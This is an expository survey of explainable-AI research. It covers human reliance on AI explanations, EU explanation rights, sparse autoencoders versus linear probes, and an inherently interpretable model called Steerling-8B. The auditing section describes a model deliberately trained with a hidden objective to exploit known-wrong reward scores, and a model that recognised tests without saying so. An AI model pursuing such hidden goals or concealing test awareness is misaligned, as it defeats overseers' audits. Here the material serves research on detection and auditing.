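In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), Pafla, Larson and Hancock tested saliency maps on a language model's answers to questions about short passages. Each of 136 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. They judged 81% of answers correctly with maps from integrated gradients, 79% with no highlighting and 72% with highlighting by other people. In a separate set of questions, they judged 68% correctly with ChatGPT's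 explanations and 73% without explanations.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and with about 15 people for each kind of explanation, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants found the human highlighting much more helpful than the maps from integrated gradients, although they did no better with it. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly a result of the study's design, because distrusting the AI helps when half its answers are wrong.

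### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give supporting details along with an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how these details affected 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Each person saw right and wrong answers from a fictional chatbot, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The researchers prepared the answers in advance using real chatbots. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

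| What came with the answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came with neither explanations nor sources, people agreed more often with the wrong ones than the right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones only when sources were provided.

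These figures also show how an explanation can improve people's accuracy without making them good judges of an answer. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and people agree with it at the rates in the table. They would be right 0.9 × 67.2% + 0.1 × 21.8% ≈ 63% of the time without explanations and about 72% of the time with them. Someone who always agreed with the chatbot would be right even more often, 90% of the time. The better the chatbot, the more accuracy people gain from anything that makes them agree with it more often, including a meaningless explanation.

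Some explanations contradicted themselves, which did help people reject wrong answers. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned them, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. A more capable model might also contradict itself less often, leaving people with fewer clues to its mistakes.

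Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some people treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, which would be dangerous if a chatbot invented the links. The sources in this experiment were real and generally accurate.

Written reasons may also make people too ready to reject ideas. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened ideas with an AI's advice. Those who also read the AI's reasons were especially likely to follow its recommendations to reject ideas, including ones that an expert panel thought should go forward.

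### Letting people ask questions

A conversation might meet Pafla and colleagues' criterion better, because people can ask about whatever puzzles them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people and ten loan applications. Participants made a decision, saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and decided again. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot powered by GPT-4. The explanations included SHAP scores, a decision tree and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see what the AI would recommend.

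When people first disagreed with the AI's advice, those given explanations switched to it in about 57% of cases, compared with 31% for those without. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better. It was 62% with the advice alone, 65% with the dashboard, 67% with the basic scripted chatbot and 63% with GPT-4.

The additional switching corrected some mistakes and introduced others. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched 35% of the time with advice alone and 60% of the time with the basic scripted chatbot. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own decision 57% of the time with advice alone, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 group also did worst at identifying which facts mattered most to the AI, although they spent the longest on the study, 62 minutes on average.

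This casts doubt on the idea that letting people probe a system is enough to prevent overreliance. All the groups with explanations had a tool for changing one fact and seeing the effect, which is much of what the clinic's score provides. However, participants only had to look at two kinds of explanation for each application, so some may never have used the tool. The tool also showed how the AI would respond to a different applicant, not whether its advice about the current one was right.

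### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles about tasks in which people choose among fixed options. AI advice with explanations improved average performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the improvement from adding explanations would be less than one percentage point.

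Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from what they compare explanations with. A study that compares explained advice with no advice will usually find a benefit, but most of that benefit comes from the advice. The effect of adding explanations was also larger in studies with a high risk of bias (0.28) than in those with a low risk (0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero). The type of explanation made no significant difference. For counterfactual explanations, the estimated effect was −0.02, though with a wide margin of error.

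Explanations can help in some cases even when their average effect is near zero. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* covers three studies of mushroom hunting with an AI and reports that visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and better decisions. Pafla and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Regina de Brito Duarte and colleagues, in which explanations helped groups judge how far to rely on an AI when classifying mushrooms as edible or inedible.

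Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that such successes are rare because explanations seldom let people verify the answer. A highlighted word may show what influenced a model, but usually not whether the model drew the right conclusion. A picture of a mushroom may be different, because it can direct people to a feature they can check for themselves. Kim and colleagues' results fit this idea, since people can check an answer against a source or notice that two numbers in an explanation contradict the conclusion.

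Verifiability also helps explain why highlighting the right passage made so little difference in the 2024 reading experiment. Participants could already check the answers without help because they had the whole text and it was short enough to read. An explanation is most likely to be useful when it makes checking an answer possible or much quicker, and when the person knows enough to do the check.

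In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the most useful addition for spotting a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they contained no information about how the chatbot had arrived at them. This result is awkward for surrogates because checking an answer is different from understanding a model. Someone who wants to know Brazil's population would probably get less help from an accurate circuit diagram than from a source. But a person who wants to know why a lender turned them down often has nothing to look up, and the law gives some of these people a right to an explanation.

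### What European law requires

Atakishiyev and colleagues trace the "right to explanation" to a recital in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. The binding articles cover fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

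In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision, in a case about a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to what the clinic's staff can do with their score.

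The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision made using an AI system. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit and public benefits, and it can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

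The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

Neither law requires a company to explain every number inside a model, so a surrogate could in principle be enough. A rationale is the easiest kind to produce and read, but it is a poor choice on its own. In the loan experiment described earlier, Claude usually did not mention an applicant's religion even when adding it had changed the decision. A saliency map could point to the right part of an application and still leave the applicant unsure how a different entry would have affected the decision.

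A tested counterfactual is more promising. A lender could change one detail of the application, run the model several times and report how often the decision changed. This would give the applicant the kind of information the court suggested without requiring access to the model's internals. But the lender would have to choose which details to change, and could miss one that affects the decision.

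A lender could also use the language model only to extract facts from documents, and leave the decision to a published rule like the clinic's score. The rule would be an exact explanation of how those facts led to the decision, and an applicant could contest any fact the model extracted wrongly. Pafla and colleagues note that it is often unclear when an explanation is good enough to satisfy the law, but the lender could defend this one more easily than reasons written by the model.

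## Where surrogates help developers and auditors

Developers and auditors can often check an explanation of a model, which a person reading a chatbot's answer usually can't do. They can run the model again, label new examples or search the training data. So they can use a surrogate that is often wrong, as long as they have another way to find its mistakes.

| Use | What checks the result | What happens if the surrogate is wrong |
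|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | New data, labelled for the proposed concept | The hypothesis fails and the researcher drops it |
| Finding faults in training data | Reading the examples | Someone wastes time reading |
| Detecting a known property | Labelled examples kept out of training | Some cases slip through, at a rate the test can estimate |
| Steering behaviour | The model's output | The output misses the point or becomes garbled |
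| Auditing before release | Follow-up experiments, and trials with planted faults | A real fault may go unnoticed |
| Scientific discovery | Measurements of the world | A quirk of the model passes for a fact about nature |

### Detecting a known property

A developer who wants to catch harmful requests takes the category "harmful" from the company's policy. Importing this category causes no problem, even if the model does not represent requests that way, as long as something in its activations separates harmful requests from the rest. The developer still needs to know whether sparse autoencoder features detect harmful requests better than an ordinary probe does.

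Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers trained on autoencoder features with five standard types of classifier trained on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, the feature-based classifiers used only the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The researchers then tested whether a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data would do better on new examples if the feature-based classifiers were among the options.

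With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help more when data were poor, because a short list of meaningful features leaves less room for fitting noise. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, features did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

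Features also performed poorly when the text changed. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that the language mattered.

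Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that features did slightly better than ordinary probes when the researchers used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. On 60 of the datasets, with this method, features outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied them to the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

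In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for harmful intent. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks attached, and tested them on new requests with different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking only how many words a dangerous passage contained. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, and training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap.

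Some of the loss occurred when the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, since an ordinary probe also did worse on the rebuilt versions. The team could not tell whether the rest came from a fault in the autoencoder or from harmful intent not being a simple combination of the model's concepts. They gave autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because other groups had also found autoencoders weaker than simple methods. The linear probe worked well and takes little compute, which may be the more useful result for anyone who wants to monitor a model.

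Companies have still found uses for feature-based probes. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in 2025 that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, was using them to find personal data in users' messages. The probes had to work on real messages but were trained on synthetic ones because of privacy restrictions. In both sets of experiments above, feature-based probes handled other differences between training and test data worse than ordinary probes did, so a company copying Rakuten's design should test an ordinary probe alongside it.

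### Steering behaviour

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's internal state to influence what it writes. In a typical steering task, the user asks where to go today, and the response must mention the Golden Gate Bridge while staying fluent and relevant. A language model judges the response on all three criteria. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model both worked better than increasing the activity of an autoencoder feature.

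In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that these results were unfair to autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. So part of the earlier failure probably came from choosing or labelling features badly. But autoencoders are attractive mainly because they learn features without labels, and a developer who has labelled examples could also fine-tune the model on them.

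### Discovering what nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept for the method to act on, whereas in discovery the researcher has a question and the method has to propose the concept. The proposed concept may be ordinary. An editor knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

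Rajiv Movva and colleagues used an autoencoder to generate hypotheses about which headlines engage more readers. They trained it on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or selecting features directly from the representations, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

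The researcher can then label the headlines directly and ignore the features. A feature for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but the researcher can still use the new labels to test whether surprise predicts clicks. Labeling the data directly can also reveal that a feature's own label is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

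The evidence from training data is less favourable to the distinction. While preparing their experiment on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences, and doubt that they would have noticed this one using ordinary probes alone. The correction also helped the ordinary probe that later outperformed the features, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

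Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels. Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result of the vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

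But the ordinary probe had also flagged many sentences that really were ungrammatical, so the researchers could have found the problem that way. Similarly, in a dataset of human and AI writing, a punctuation feature revealed that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe for AI writing, run on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, was also most active on punctuation. Researchers can therefore make such discoveries with simple probes too, if they look at what activates them. Features are more convenient because public databases already label many of them, and because several features can reveal several faults, whereas a probe gives only one direction.

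Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders may also be useful for known concepts. Their distinction between discovery and work with known concepts fits the headline study and most of the detection results, but the CoLA case shows that a task can involve discovery without requiring an autoencoder. The results of discovery are reliably quick to check. A bad suggestion about a dataset wastes a few minutes of reading, whereas a bad detector lets harmful requests through.

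### Auditing a model before release

Auditors look for faults that nobody has specified, so an audit resembles discovery. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such a fault by training a model with a hidden objective, to earn high scores from the automated systems that rate responses during training, even where those systems were known to be wrong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and a fourth that could only prompt the model did not.

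The successful teams could use autoencoder features, but they could also search the training data, so the contest did not show that the features were necessary. The contest is better evidence for giving auditors access than for using any one method. Smith and colleagues remain particularly enthusiastic about this kind of exploratory debugging, despite their negative results.

If a surrogate points to a fault, the auditor can look for it by other means. In Anthropic's 2026 work on Opus 4.6, for example, English descriptions of activations led researchers to badly translated training examples, which anyone could check by reading them. The researchers also estimated how often the model recognised a test without saying so, but they had no comparable confirmation of those estimates.

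An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The model may have no serious fault, or the fault may involve a concept that the autoencoder missed or labelled as something harmless. Researchers can test for such misses by deliberately training an objective into a model and checking whether auditors find it. These tests may still make audits look more reliable than they are if planted objectives are easier to find than those that arise by accident.

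### Learning about the world

Scientists hope that a model which predicts something well has learned how that thing works, and that they can extract what the model has learned. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object that research of this kind interprets the model, not the world. A discovery then requires both that the surrogate describes the model correctly and that the model describes nature correctly.

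In the strongest example, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, then probed the models and found that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics. A perfectly faithful explanation of these models would therefore have been a poor guide to gravity. Different rules can produce the same predictions, just as several circuits can explain one output, so accuracy does not establish which rule a model uses.

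Researchers have used autoencoders to find features for binding sites and structural motifs in models trained on protein sequences. Biologists already knew about these sites and motifs, so this was not a biological discovery, but it is encouraging because nobody had supplied the concepts. Peng and colleagues describe protein features that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures, and these could suggest new hypotheses for experiments.

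Models of single cells have been more disappointing. The attention patterns in two of them linked genes that tend to be active together. But biologists wanted to know which genes regulate which, and genes can be active together without either controlling the other. In other tests, such models predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did.

Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers should encourage models to learn reusable mechanisms during training, because they cannot count on extracting them afterwards. This advice is reasonable for models of cells and orbits, but it applies less to the headline study, where researchers only needed the text model to suggest a pattern and the evidence came from readers' behaviour.

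### Training a model to be readable

Developers can also try to make a language model readable while they train it. Barez and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as making the weights or attention sparse. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, go further by giving the model a list of named concepts to use. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of writing one token after another.

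The team at the company Guide Labs first had a language model tag 44 million short passages with their topics, purpose and tone. They grouped about 14 million different tags into clusters, removed the incoherent ones, merged near-duplicates and had a language model name those that remained. This produced a library of 33,732 concepts, which a smaller model then used to label the whole training corpus.

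Steerling learns to predict these labels as well as the missing tokens. Just before its output, a concept module divides the hidden state into three parts, each of which contributes to the score of a candidate token $y$:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for concepts without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The vector $W_y$ converts each part into a contribution to the token's logit, $\ell_y$. If the three parts contribute 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the logit is 4.

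Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to meet two conditions. The first, agreement, means that the attribution correctly predicts what an intervention will do:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \leq \xi$$

$\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the predicted change, and $\xi$ is the permitted error. If "baseball" contributes 0.6 to a token's logit and someone halves that concept's activity in the module, the logit should fall by 0.3, and it falls by exactly that amount because the remaining step is a simple sum.

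The other condition is validity, meaning that training must have prepared the model for the states an intervention creates. Deleting a word or replacing it with zeros can disrupt an ordinary language model, so the result may be weak evidence of the word's usual role. Steerling's training includes masked tokens throughout, so masking a word is a much better test of how the model behaves without it. This addresses the problem of choosing a baseline for a saliency map.

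However, Steerling's own saliency maps use integrated gradients, which move gradually from the mask's embedding to the word's. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a path through states that the model was trained on. Training masks whole tokens, so it covers only the two ends of the path, not the mixtures in between.

Agreement at the output is also a limited achievement. The sum is exact whatever the concepts are, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. A large remainder would make the explanation empty, so the team trains the model to keep it small. The module also does not explain why "baseball" became active. That is determined in the transformer below it, which Madsen and colleagues do not claim people can understand.

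Steering exposed a failure of validity in Steerling itself. To steer the model, the developers add a concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers. At the end of the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the developers added them. The developers attributed this to the lack of such additions in training. On a score from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, steering got 1.02, while prompting the model with a written request got 1.16. After further training that included added concepts, steering reached 1.15, about the same as prompting, even though the model was built for steering.

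### What readability costs

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, using amounts of compute that varied by a factor of a thousand. They report that the module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant across scales.

Comparisons with other models are harder to interpret. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%, with scores from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap cannot all be due to the concepts. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, and five comparable models averaged about 45%. Steerling's scores are respectable for the computing power it used, but nobody has yet shown that a model of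 this design can match the best systems.

The team also had to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text, and anyone who wanted a substantially different library would have to relabel the text and retrain the model.

### Fixed categories

Steerling's categories are imported, as its developers openly acknowledge. But unlike the labels on an autoencoder's features, they shape the model from the start. Once a model has learned to compute with "baseball", the category belongs to the model as well as to the people who supplied it. Because the library is fixed in advance, two training runs will also share the same list of names, whereas autoencoders trained with different seeds do not.

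A concept's label can still misdescribe how the model uses the concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. The variable's contribution to the output would be correct, but its label would leave out the gender information. They call this leakage, and they use several training methods to reduce it.

Annotators also saw the words most strongly associated with a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. This is good evidence that the names are understandable, though it covers only 34 concepts and concerns the training text rather than the model itself. For the model, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes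 fit the concept's name, with an average of 3.77 out of 5.

Steerling has about 101,000 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. The developers report that the concept module accounts for 88% of the size of the contributions to the model's predictions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a typical prediction a person could read. To understand an unnamed concept, someone would have to look at what activates it and choose a label, as with an autoencoder.

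A fixed library of concepts is convenient for an auditor checking whether the model relied on a concept it contains. But a hidden objective that nobody anticipated would probably not be in the library, so the auditor would have to look for it among the unnamed concepts, in the remainder, or under a harmless-sounding name.
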